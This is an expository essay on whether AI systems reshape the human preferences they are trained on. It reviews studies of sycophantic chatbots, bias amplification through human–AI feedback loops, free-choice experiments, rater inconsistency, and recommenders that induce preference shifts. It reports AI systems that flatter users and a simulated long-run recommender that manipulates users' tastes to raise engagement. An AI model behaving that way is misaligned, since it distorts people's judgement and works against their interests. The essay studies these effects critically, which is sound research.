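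Cheng's team asked participants to give ratings about a single quarrel, minutes after the conversation with the chatbot. A participant might feel more in the right because her view of what happened has changed, or because the chatbot never brought up her friend's side. An exploratory analysis supports the second explanation, since the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person significantly less often. Neither explanation involves a change in what she thinks friends owe each other. In the live experiment, nobody knew who had really been in the right, so the ratings show that the chatbot influenced people but not whose judgement it made worse.

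### When agreement wins approval without changing opinions

How much people approve of a system can also differ from how much it influences them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions: one to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, one to be strongly sycophantic, and a baseline with no added personality. Each of 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of these versions and gave their opinions before and after.

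Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, that version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version. Training on satisfaction alone would therefore push the model away from the most accurate version.

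But the version people talked to made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions. The main sign of influence was that people who had talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence in their views than those who had talked to the baseline. The null result is weak evidence because only about 50 people talked to each version. It also covers only how often people changed their opinions, and people can become more extreme without changing sides. Naveed and Fain cite an earlier study by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic political conversations made people's views more extreme and made people more certain of them.

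The baseline model already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, and instructing it to be more sycophantic didn't significantly raise its ratings for respect, satisfaction or trust. If approval levels off like this, training for approval may eventually stop making a model more flattering, unless users' expectations change.

### How a model exaggerates what people taught it

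None of the people in these experiments supplied training data for the chatbots they talked to. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces how judgements passed from one group of people to a model, and from the model to another group.

Fifty participants each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but the participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. It answered "sad" for 65% of new groups.

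The network exaggerated people's bias towards answering "sad" because exaggerating is a good way to predict noisy answers. If people answered "sad" 53% of the time whatever faces they saw, a network that answered "sad" at random 53% of the time would match their answers in 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2% of cases. A network that always answered "sad" would match 53%. When the researchers trained a network on random labels with this slight tilt, it answered "sad" every time. A network trained on accurate labels with the same tilt showed a bias of only 3%.

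RLHF can exaggerate preferences in a similar way, even when the reward model is accurate. If raters prefer ornate prose 53% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a lead of just 0.12 points, which matches their weak preference. But the system then trains to score as highly as possible, and ornate prose scores higher every time. Unless something else in the training restrains it, a model can end up writing ornate prose almost always for people who barely prefer it. Ruth would then read far more of it than her January choices warranted.

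In the next stage, 50 new participants first judged the faces without the network, answering "sad" in 49.9% of practice trials on average. They then did 300 more trials, in which they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. The share of "sad" among their initial answers rose from 50.7% in the first block of these trials to 61.4% in the last. They couldn't have been copying the network's answer to the same faces, because they hadn't seen it yet.

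When the researchers replaced the network with people at the same point in the chain, the bias didn't grow. Part of the difference came from what participants believed about their partner. Participants who thought the network was another person reached only 55.3% in the last block.

An algorithm's influence sometimes improved people's judgements. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points raised their estimates by about two points. An accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. By Glickman and Sharot's measures, the two algorithms had equally large effects, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. So a company can't rely on raters to tell it whether its system has influenced them.

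These experiments changed people's perception, and the researchers could call one change a bias and another an improvement because they knew how many dots were moving. Taste in prose has no known correct answer to check against, so the researchers couldn't have classified Ruth's change of taste this way.

The last experiment came closer to testing social attitudes. It used Stable Diffusion, a system that makes images from text. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 32.4% of trials before seeing these pictures and in 38.2% afterwards. A control group that looked at fractals showed no such rise. But these choices still reflect beliefs about who is likely to hold the job, and someone can hold such a belief while thinking that the job should go to other people more often.

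Glickman and Sharot leave open how long any of these effects last. They also didn't retrain the network on the answers of the people it had biased, so their experiment shows a bias growing over one pass through the loop. We can't tell from it whether the bias would grow again on a second pass or level off.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

The best evidence so far on lasting changes is the main experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. They randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none at all. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so any change that built up over time had to be in the person.

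People usually preferred to take personal problems to close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted through the three weeks. The sycophantic group also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social lives (5.51 points, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), although they spent about as much time with others.

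The researchers' explanation is that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises people's expectations of everybody else. People in the neutral group felt less understood by the chatbot than by other humans, by 0.56 points, while the gap in the sycophantic group was only 0.13. This smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers randomised which chatbot people used, not how understood they felt. Someone who was already growing unhappy with her friends might also start to feel less understood by them.

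If the explanation is right, the change affects how people judge ordinary parts of their lives outside training, as well as the answers they give as feedback. Of the changes in these studies, this is the closest to a change in sensibility. For example, a woman might come away from dinner with a friend less satisfied because the friend didn't immediately see her point.

But the change is small, and the evidence has gaps. The researchers planned the satisfaction measure in advance but classed it as exploratory. They found no effect on intellectual humility, and people in the sycophantic group didn't come to rate themselves more highly relative to the average person. The experiment included a group with no chatbot, but the drop in satisfaction is relative to the neutral chatbot, so it doesn't show how the sycophantic chatbot compares with no AI. The surveys ended with the three weeks, so they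 can't distinguish a new standard for friendship from a mood that fades a week after the last conversation. To do that, researchers would have to take the chatbot away and ask again months later. None of these experiments yet establishes a lasting change of values.

Ibrahim and colleagues found a conflict that a value learner would have to resolve. When asked what they wanted when seeking advice, 228 people put much more weight on emotional support and validation from people close to them than from an AI. Another 500 people tried three chatbots, one of them sycophantic, without being told which was which. Of these, 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best. The two groups were different people, so we can't tell how many changed their minds. But a company would build a different chatbot if it relied on what people said beforehand than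 if it relied on what they chose after trying the options.

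## Tests that separate shaped preferences from revealed ones

When someone's stated preferences differ before and after using a system, a value learner needs to determine whether the system or the questions caused the difference. Psychologists have spent decades studying a narrower version of this problem, which is whether choosing something makes people like it more.

Jack Brehm devised the free-choice experiment in 1956 to test whether choosing something changes how much people like it. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about the same, then rate everything again. Typically the chosen item's rating goes up and the rejected item's goes down. Psychologists call this spreading, and for about fifty years they took it as evidence that choosing changes preferences. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having turned down something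 attractive, which people relieve by deciding they never liked it much. If that's right, every comparison a rater makes changes the preference it was supposed to measure.

### Ratings can spread when nobody changes

Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that people's ratings of chosen and rejected items can move apart even when their preferences don't change. A rating is an imperfect measure of how much someone likes a thing. If a person gives two items the same rating and then picks one, her choice is evidence that she already liked it better. We should therefore expect her to rate it higher next time, whether or not choosing changed her preferences.

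Suppose every rater likes one passage at 7 out of 10 and another at 5, and these likings never change. Each rating is one point too high or one point too low, with equal chance, so the better-liked passage gets a 6 or an 8 and the other gets a 4 or a 6. Some raters will give both passages a 6. Suppose we then ask 100 of these raters to choose between the two passages.

Suppose that, of 100 people, 90 choose the passage they like better and 10 choose the other by mistake. When they all rate the passages again, the one each person likes better gets an average of 7 and the other an average of 5. The chosen passage leads by two points among the 90 and trails by two among the 10, so its average lead is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 points. Because the gap was zero in the first ratings, choosing seems to have added 1.6 points, when it added nothing.

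Chen and Risen's solution was to have a second group rate the items twice before choosing. With the numbers above, this rate-rate-choose group also shows a gap of 1.6 points, which the choice can't have caused because it comes after both ratings. If choosing does widen each rater's gap by 0.4 points, the rate-choose-rate group will show 2.0 points and the rate-rate-choose group will still show 1.6. The difference between the groups is the 0.4-point effect of choosing.

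(The example uses equal first ratings for a reason. Chen and Risen offered a proof that the artefact always makes ratings spread, but Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof fails when the first ratings differ. The artefact can then even push ratings together. They agree that the original design is flawed, but they think that so many findings in the same direction probably point to a real effect.)

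The same mistake can occur with data that contains only choices. Chen and Risen discuss an experiment in which four-year-olds chose between two of three stickers they had rated equally, A and B. The children who picked A were then offered B, the rejected sticker, or C. They took B only 37% of the time, compared with 53% among children who had been handed A without choosing. The lower figure could arise even if rejecting B didn't make the children like it less. If each child has some slight order of preference, picking A over B leaves three equally likely orders: ABC, ACB and CAB. B beats C in only one of them, so we'd expect about 33% to take B.

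### What is left after the correction

Chen and Risen tried their design on 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints and chose between the ones they had ranked seventh and ninth. The chosen print gained an average of 2.20 places on the rejected one in the rate-choose-rate group and 1.75 in the rate-rate-choose group. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. With the traditional analysis, the researchers would have reported a significant effect of choosing.

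These students made a dozen choices and knew they would receive only one of the prints they picked, so perhaps they had little to rationalise. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would get the print they chose, and the gains were 1.94 and 0.94 places. The difference, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), suggests that choosing caused about half of the spreading.

Later studies have mostly found that a real effect remains after correcting for the artefact. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, pooled four corrected experiments and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, less than half the 0.61 in an earlier summary of uncorrected experiments. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 corrected studies of 2,191 people and found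 an effect of 0.40, with a confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.49 and no sign that researchers had withheld null results. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports an experiment that asked participants to compare the items directly and found no evidence of change, but one null result is weak evidence against 43 studies.

Researchers can also avoid the artefact by making sure the choice reveals nothing about existing preferences. In one experiment that Izuma and Murayama review, participants thought they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed up for two milliseconds, but the screen had shown only nonsense strings of letters. Participants still came to give higher ratings to the destinations they had supposedly chosen, but not when a computer did the choosing. Choice blindness experiments avoid the artefact in a similar way.

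Choosing something can also shift preferences beyond the chosen item. Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, had people choose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. Participants then became more likely to agree with a political belief that their candidate later revealed, whether it was left-wing or right-wing. A rater who picks an answer for its tidy layout might likewise come to agree slightly more with the opinions in it.

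So asking for comparisons probably shapes raters a little. We don't know from these experiments whether small shifts accumulate or cancel out over the thousands of comparisons a paid annotator makes.

### Asking the same rater again

The rate-rate-choose design gives a group average. A company that already employs raters will also want to know which of their answers it can rely on, and the cheapest way to find out is to ask them the same questions again.

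If a rater sees exactly the same pair of answers a week later and picks the other one, she may never have had a settled preference. If she changes her choice when the company rewords the question, her choice depends partly on the wording. If she picks whichever answer is on the left, even after the two swap places, she is responding to their position on the screen. Survey researchers would call this habit satisficing, which means settling for the first answer that seems good enough.

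Ghafouri and colleagues use such tests to sort raters' answers into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. They would discard it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference depends on what came to mind at the time. They would improve the question and treat the answer with caution.
- A measurement artefact comes from a confusing task or a careless reading. They would fix the task or screen the raters.
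- A genuine preference holds up over time and across wordings, and predicts what the person does. They would train on it.

In most preference datasets, no rater judges the same item twice, so nobody can run these tests on them. Ghafouri and colleagues found two datasets in which the same person scored pairs of very similar items. In PRISM, people score AI answers out of 100, and in PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful various requests are, also out of 100. The two scores in a pair differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

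The researchers then looked at the 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the prompt and answer were identical. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Of the 44 cases, they classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view.

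These proportions are less informative than they look. The researchers distinguished non-attitudes from constructed preferences by the content of the exchange. If they thought it gave nobody a reason to have an opinion, as with "Hello", they called the answer a non-attitude. If it raised real but conflicting considerations, as with Kanye West, they called it constructed. That may be a sensible guess, but the repeated scores show only that the person was inconsistent, not why.

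To test rewording, the researchers picked three pairs of requests from PluriHarms that they judged to mean the same thing. In 17% of cases, the same person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. Both requests were technical, but the second presented its aim as maximising power output, so this person may not have realised it was dangerous. A rewording test works only if both versions mean the same thing to the person reading them.

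### Removing the inconsistent raters

When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent raters, as a company might naturally do, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests as more harmful than the less consistent half did, by about 13 points on average.

If inconsistency were random noise, removing it would leave the average roughly where it was, so this finding is good evidence that inconsistency isn't harmless. But it doesn't show that the consistent raters were right, since someone who gives 100 to everything is perfectly consistent. Part of the link could also be arithmetic, because a rater whose scores are near the top of the scale has less room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues say that whether filtering improves the reward model remains an open question.

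A company that filters its raters this way would presumably end up with a more cautious system. It may have good reasons to want one, but it shouldn't describe the change as only removing noise, because it has also changed whose judgements count. It couldn't have predicted whom to leave out, because the raters' demographics, politics and psychology explained almost none of their inconsistency.

### Choosing who gets the kidney

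People also judge inconsistently when the stakes would be high and they are paying attention. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight facts, including how many children depended on them, how long they had been waiting and how many violent crimes they had committed. The main analysis covers 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of five sessions over up to two weeks.

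Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and which patient appeared on the left, so people wouldn't recognise the repeats. Participants departed from their usual answer in about 6% to 20% of cases, depending on the scenario. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would do so in a little over a third of cases, because her usual answer is whichever one she happened to give more often. Participants were most consistent when almost every fact favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts conflicted.

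Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight they gave each fact. The further apart two sessions were, the more their models differed, though the trend was weak. This could mean that people's moral priorities were drifting, but a model fitted to 60 noisy answers will vary somewhat from session to session even if the person's priorities stay the same. People who answered the repeated questions inconsistently also tended to have unstable models.

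The researchers then trained AI models to predict people's choices. The error rate was higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap ranged from 5 percentage points for a model trained on everyone's answers together to 16 points for one trained on each person separately, though the pooled model did worse for everyone. Predictions for the unstable group usually got worse as time passed after training.

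Some prediction error is inevitable. If a person gives her less usual answer 20% of the time for no discernible reason, no model can predict her answers correctly more than 80% of the time. But such noise wouldn't explain why the error grows over time, because it wouldn't make Thursday's answers harder to predict than Tuesday's.

The steadier participants gradually relied on fewer facts. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have got tired and taken shortcuts, or may have worked out what mattered most to them. A value learner should prefer their early answers if they were tired and their later ones if they were learning. The researchers conclude that we can't tell which happened from the choices alone, and that we need to ask people for their reasons.

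Asking a question twice within each session helps a little to distinguish a change of mind from guessing. If a rater picks patient A both times on Monday and patient B both times on Thursday, her mind, or at least her mood, has probably changed. If she splits her answers on both days, she is more likely to be guessing. A company could use these results to choose which raters to interview.

### What consistency leaves out

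None of the participants in the kidney study had been using an AI system between sessions, so the study measures how unstable people's judgements are when no system is optimising for their approval. A system's influence could make people more or less consistent. The table shows four things that might have happened to Ruth, the rater whose taste moved from plain prose to ornate.

| | Ruth answers the same way each time | Ruth's answers change |
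|---|---|---|
| **The feedback process shaped her preference** | Months of reading the model's prose have given her a firm taste for ornament | She picks whichever passage the screen shows first |
| **It did not** | She has liked plain prose since she was at school | She thinks it over at home and decides she was wrong |

Consistency tests show whether Ruth's preferences are stable, but they don't separate shaped preferences from revealed ones. If a taste for ornate prose has been firmly implanted in her, she will pass every test above. She will choose the ornate passage again next week, when the question is reworded, and on either side of the screen. But she will fail the repetition test if she thinks carefully and changes her mind, because she will answer the same question differently.

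A company that filters out inconsistent raters might therefore lose the people who reconsider their judgements and keep those whom the system has influenced most. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look reliable, even if the company meant something else.

Consistency tests can still identify answers that are arbitrary or depend on how the question is displayed. But to find out whether the system caused a change in preferences, we need to know what would have happened without it.

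### Comparing raters with people who didn't use the system

We can't observe Ruth's life without the system, but we can compare groups. Suppose a company recruits 200 people and randomly gives half of them the system for six months. At the start, both groups pick the ornate passage 40% of the time. At the end, those who used the system pick it 60% of the time, and the rest pick it 45% of the time. Five points of the rise would have happened anyway, so the system's influence was about 15 points on average.

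Both groups have to take the same taste test at the same times, so that any effect of the test shows up in both. A third group that judges human writers' prose would separate the effect of the model's prose from the effect of judging prose every day. If that group also ended up at 60%, the daily judging would be the cause, not the model's prose.

The comparison gives only an average effect, so Ruth can't learn from it whether the system changed her. If the system pushed half its users towards ornate prose and the other half towards plain prose, the average effect could be zero even though every user had changed. The comparison also requires people to use the system before anyone knows how it will affect them.

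Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to get around that last problem by predicting the influence in advance. Recommender systems decide which videos or posts to show someone next. The researchers wanted to use records of how people had behaved with old recommenders to predict how a new one would influence them.

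The method uses a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences from the items she has seen and picked so far. A formula similar to Bradley-Terry turns those preferences into a probability for each item she might pick next. Training adjusts the network's estimates until the predicted picks match the real ones, so the network implicitly learns how preferences change in response to what people see.

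To test a new recommender, the researchers let it choose items for a simulated user. The network predicts which one she would pick, that pick is added to her history, and the recommender chooses again. Repeating this many times forecasts how her preferences would develop.

These tests also need a baseline, ideally how people's preferences would develop if they could see everything on offer and decide for themselves. Since nobody can do that, Carroll and colleagues use a recommender that shows items at random, and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". They then take the items a user picks under the new recommender and ask how much she would have valued them if her preferences had developed under the random one. A large drop in value suggests that the new recommender has changed what she likes to match what it shows.

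Researchers compared three recommenders on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. The first aimed only at the next pick, and the second aimed at long-run engagement. The third also aimed at the long run, but the researchers rewarded it for showing items that users would have valued without its influence.

| Value of the items users picked, judged by | Short-sighted | Long-run | Long-run with safeguard |
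|---|---|---|---|
| their preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| the preferences they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| the preferences they'd have developed with random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender scores by far the highest on the usual measure, in the top row. But if it hadn't changed its users, they would have disliked what they were picking. The gap between the top and bottom rows is 8.58 points for the long-run recommender, 3.70 for the short-sighted one and 0.71 for the one with the safeguard. The last one does well, as expected, because the researchers trained it on these measures.

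Those figures rely on knowing the users' true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues used the network's estimates instead, the gap for the long-run recommender was 3.53 rather than 8.58. The estimates still ranked the recommenders in the right order, but a company relying on them would have greatly underestimated the harm from the worst one.

The simulation also shows a problem with using consistency as a test. The researchers designed the users to choose less erratically in certain regions of taste, which raised engagement there, and the long-run recommender drove their preferences towards one spot. A user who ends up in such a region would do better on a repeated-question test than before because the system had changed her preferences.

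It would be unwise to conclude much about real people from this. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting where manipulation would be rewarded, and real users' preferences change in more complicated ways. The method also needs a correct formula for how preferences lead to choices, which the researchers can't check directly in people. The random-feed baseline is debatable too, because someone who watches random videos for a month will pick up tastes from them. An equivalent baseline for a chatbot is even less clear, since nobody wants to talk to one that produces random text.

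### Taking the influence away, or pointing it out

Once a control group has shown that a system changed people's preferences, a company can remove the system and ask about those preferences again later. If Ruth goes back to preferring plain prose after a month without the system, her taste for ornament depended on continued exposure to it. If she still prefers ornate prose after a year, it is more likely that her sensibility changed. The company has to keep the control group going for that year too, because people's tastes change over time anyway.

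One free-choice experiment comes close to such a test. Researchers measured how far people's ratings of the chosen and rejected options had spread apart immediately after they chose, and again three years later. Hornsby and Love cite it as evidence that the effect of choosing can last. Izuma and Murayama doubt this because the control choices took place three years after the first session. By then, people's choices may have become a better or worse guide to their original preferences, so the correction might not work. The two conditions also differed significantly at the start, but the researchers didn't report a significant difference after three years. For now, the experiment is weak evidence of a lasting change.

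Removal tests are easy to misread. If Ruth's taste for ornate prose fades after the system is removed, that doesn't prove the plain taste was her real one, since people also lose their French when they stop speaking it. If the taste persists, the system may still have helped form it, because its influence can last after it is gone.

A company can also tell Ruth how the system influenced her and ask whether she stands by her answer. This is a good way to catch preferences that depend on a false belief. If she liked a passage because she thought a famous novelist wrote it, she may change her mind when she learns that a model wrote it. But knowing about an influence doesn't always weaken it. When Cheng's team ran experiments on quarrels, an AI label didn't make the replies detectably less persuasive.

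The disclosure can change Ruth's answer. She might renounce ornate prose out of embarrassment if the company tells her that its model "distorted" her taste, but cling to it if the company says the model "developed" her taste. The company could test for this by randomly giving raters different descriptions of the same facts. If their answers depend on the description, the disclosure has constructed another preference.

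## Whether a shaped sensibility can be separated from what shaped it

A company with a good control group can measure how much its system has changed its raters. It might then hope to subtract that change and train on what is left.

Suppose Ruth and a hundred other raters score ornate passages out of 10. Their average is 4 before they start reading the model's prose and rises to 7 after six months. A control group that never sees the model's prose goes from 4 to 5 over the same period. The raters' average would therefore have risen by one point anyway, and the model's prose added the other two. The company could subtract 2 points from the later average and treat 5 as what the raters really think.

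The 2 points are a sound estimate of the system's influence. But by subtracting them, the company treats them as distortion. If the model's prose taught the raters to hear things they used to miss, the company would be throwing away what they had learned. The general argument goes like this:

1. A rater's judgements come from her sensibility.
2. Prolonged use of a system can alter the sensibility itself, as well as particular judgements.
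3. To remove the distortion from her judgements, someone has to say which part of the change is distortion.
4. Saying so requires a standpoint, such as her changed sensibility, her earlier one or another person's.
5. Other influences shaped every one of those standpoints.
6. So nobody can subtract the distortion without making a normative choice, meaning a choice about whose judgement ought to count.

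Step 2 is a factual claim, and there is still little evidence for it. The three-week chatbot experiment came closest to showing such a change, but its effects were small.

Step 5 matters less to the argument than it seems to. Even if the company found a reader whom nothing had ever influenced, it would still have to decide whether to defer to her, and it's hard to see why it should, since she would never have read a book. Calling something a distortion already implies a standard, so the conclusion follows without step 5, which only rules out the idea that an uninfluenced standpoint should be preferred by default.

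The conclusion is also fairly modest, because a normative choice needn't be arbitrary. People who say that a sensibility can't be separated from its influences often mean something stronger. They may mean that no uninfluenced version of it exists (a causal claim), that no data could identify the distorted part (an evidential claim), or that there is no fact about which part is distorted (a constitutive claim).

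### Nobody starts without influences

Something had also shaped Ruth's plain taste in January. Perhaps her school marked her down for adjectives and her parents took a terse newspaper. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research suggesting that the conditions people grow up in affect their core values, and that tools and media change what they pay attention to. So the company can't compare Ruth with a version of her that nothing has influenced.

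A control group only has to lack the influence under study. Food and genes affect every child's height from the start, yet a trial could still show that free school milk adds half a centimetre. So the causal claim is true, but it doesn't prevent anyone from measuring the 2 points.

It does mean that we can't treat those points as a separable part of each rater's taste. Suppose half the raters had read a lot of poetry at school, and the system raised their scores by 4 points and left everyone else's unchanged. The average effect is still 2. But a poetry reader would have gained none of her 4 points without both the poems and the system, so the points can't be divided between the two, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height.

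Suitable control groups may also become harder to find. If people outside the experiment read emails and articles that language models helped to write, their 1-point rise includes some influence from AI. The experiment would measure what this system adds to the influence of other AI systems, which is useful to the company but isn't evidence of how taste would develop without AI.

The company also can't tell from the scores whether the effect is good or bad. The raters may have learned to follow an extended metaphor and explain why one image works and another doesn't, or they may have got used to the flourishes the model uses most and miss them when they're gone. The scores would be 4, 7 and 5 in either case, but we'd call the first change education and the second corruption. The fact that the system caused the change isn't enough to object to it, because people often change each other's preferences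 on purpose. Kanwal and Tran's examples include moral education and efforts to stop people smoking.

### Several accounts of the same scores

More data is unlikely to settle the matter, given a result that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes what someone does and infers what she wants.

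They describe a person with two components. Her reward function, R, is what she wants. Her planner, p, is everything that turns her wants into actions, including her biases and mistakes. Together they produce her behaviour, π:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy π and must infer the planner p and the reward R from it. Suppose Ruth picks an ornate passage over a plain one. Perhaps she values the ornate passage at 1 and the plain one at 0, and picks whichever she values more. Or perhaps she values the ornate passage at 0 and the plain one at 1, and picks whichever she values less. Both pairs of planner and reward predict the same choice, but a system that believed the first account would write her ornate prose, and one that believed the second would write her plain prose.

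Every possible reward function fits Ruth's behaviour, because we can pair any reward function with a planner that ignores it and does whatever she does. Watching her for longer won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. The system has no safe option either, because whatever it does, there is some reward function by which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

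Armstrong and Mindermann's main finding is that preferring simpler explanations, which is how scientists usually reject silly ones, doesn't rule out the seemingly silly idea that Ruth always picks what she likes less. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing a sensible account takes little more than two minus signs, so the reversed account is about as simple as the original.

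Some absurd accounts are probably simpler than any sensible one. For example, a short program could describe Ruth as wanting, at every moment, to do exactly what she is doing. She would then never make a mistake, so no influence could ever have distorted her judgement. A realistic account has to spell out which biases she has and how strong they are, which makes it longer. (Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but don't prove it, and their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.)

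The raters' scores leave the same freedom. If an average score is what ornate prose is worth to the raters plus some error, then at least three accounts fit everything the company has measured:

| Account | Worth of ornate prose | Error in January | Error in June, with the system | Error in June, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system educated the raters | 7 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| The system corrupted the raters | 5 | −1 | +2 | 0 |
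| The raters were right in January | 4 | 0 | +3 | +1 |

In every row, adding the error to the worth gives the observed scores of 4, 7 and 5. Another control group would add another column, but some choice of errors would make each account fit that column too. The data can rule out a row only given an assumption that limits the kinds of error people can make.

The usual assumption that errors are random noise is one such limit. If engineers assumed this here and pooled equal numbers of January and June scores from the raters who used the system, they would value ornate prose at about 5.5, which none of the three accounts supports.

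Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing assumptions "normative assumptions". People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. The researchers hope that, given a few simple ones, a system could learn the rest from data. So their result is a reason for a company to state its assumptions rather than give up.

Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people can supply the assumption themselves by saying which of their judgements were mistakes, because people's assessments of themselves depend on their history and on how someone presents the issue. They cite an experiment in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other one. If Ruth told the company which of her judgements were mistakes, her assessment would also come from the sensibility in dispute.

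We can learn more about what someone wants from how they reach a decision than from the decision itself. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the last two tens, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she'll probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that she'll probably lose. Her call fits both explanations. If we could see that she was calculating from the cards and ignoring Bob's manner, we'd conclude that she wanted the money, but we would still need to know what the steps in her reasoning meant. Learning how Ruth reads may be useful for the same reason, though what she says about her reading isn't a direct view of it, as the experiments on choice blindness showed.

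Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a system that can make someone pursue a goal of the system's choosing. Afterwards, she may be rational and now want that goal, or she may want what she always wanted while the system controls her behaviour. Her behaviour fits both accounts equally well. They say that a system overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves that reward function badly. This definition of manipulation is usable only by someone who already knows the reward function. It also has no natural baseline, because a system that merely left her to make her usual mistakes would count as overriding her.

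### The same numbers with a different story

Even if a company had perfect measurements of what people wanted before and after an influence, it might still be unable to tell good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this by pairing Bob, their conspiracy theorist, with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone.

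While Diana is tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energised, she values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Bob's values for seeing conspiracy material are exactly the same as Diana's for a nudge, both before and after his preferences change.

Any rule that uses only these numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike. One such rule adds up the person's satisfaction at each moment. Over three rounds, leaving someone alone scores 30, while influencing them scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. This rule therefore favours influencing both, which gets Diana off the couch but also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A rule based on initial preferences favours leaving both alone, so Bob is spared but Diana stays on the couch. Neither rule gives the right result if you think that Diana should get the nudge and Bob shouldn't see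 the conspiracy material.

Carroll and colleagues don't insist that nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reason to want some peace. They also discuss the fair objection that their model is incomplete because it leaves out whatever makes the two cases different. For example, one could add to the model that the conspiracy theories are false and that exercise makes Diana healthier. But someone has to decide which facts to add, and that requires a view about what makes an influence good or bad.

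### Values and sensibilities that refine each other

All three accounts in the table assume that ornate prose has a definite value to the raters, and that the only difficulty is finding out what it is. Sensibility theory, a view in moral philosophy associated with David Wiggins and John McDowell, gives a reason to question this.

For McDowell, a funny joke is one that merits amusement, and we can't work out what merits amusement without using a sense of humour. So he explains neither the value nor the response purely in terms of the other. Making someone laugh isn't enough to make a joke funny, because people often laugh out of nerves at jokes that aren't. But it's hard to imagine what funniness could be if it had nothing to do with what anyone finds amusing.

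Wiggins describes how values and sensibilities could develop together, each refining the other. People start with rough reactions to things. They talk about these reactions, notice finer differences between the things, and come to react more finely as a result.

Philosophers often compare values with colours. Yates (2008) explains in *Response-Dependence* that something has a response-dependent property if it has some other property that causes us to respond to it in a characteristic way. For example, a tomato's surface reflects light in a way that makes it look red to us. Yates says this allows a "qualified realism", in which tomatoes really are red even though redness depends partly on how we see. McDowell thinks the comparison has limits, because a joke has to merit laughter as well as cause it to be funny.

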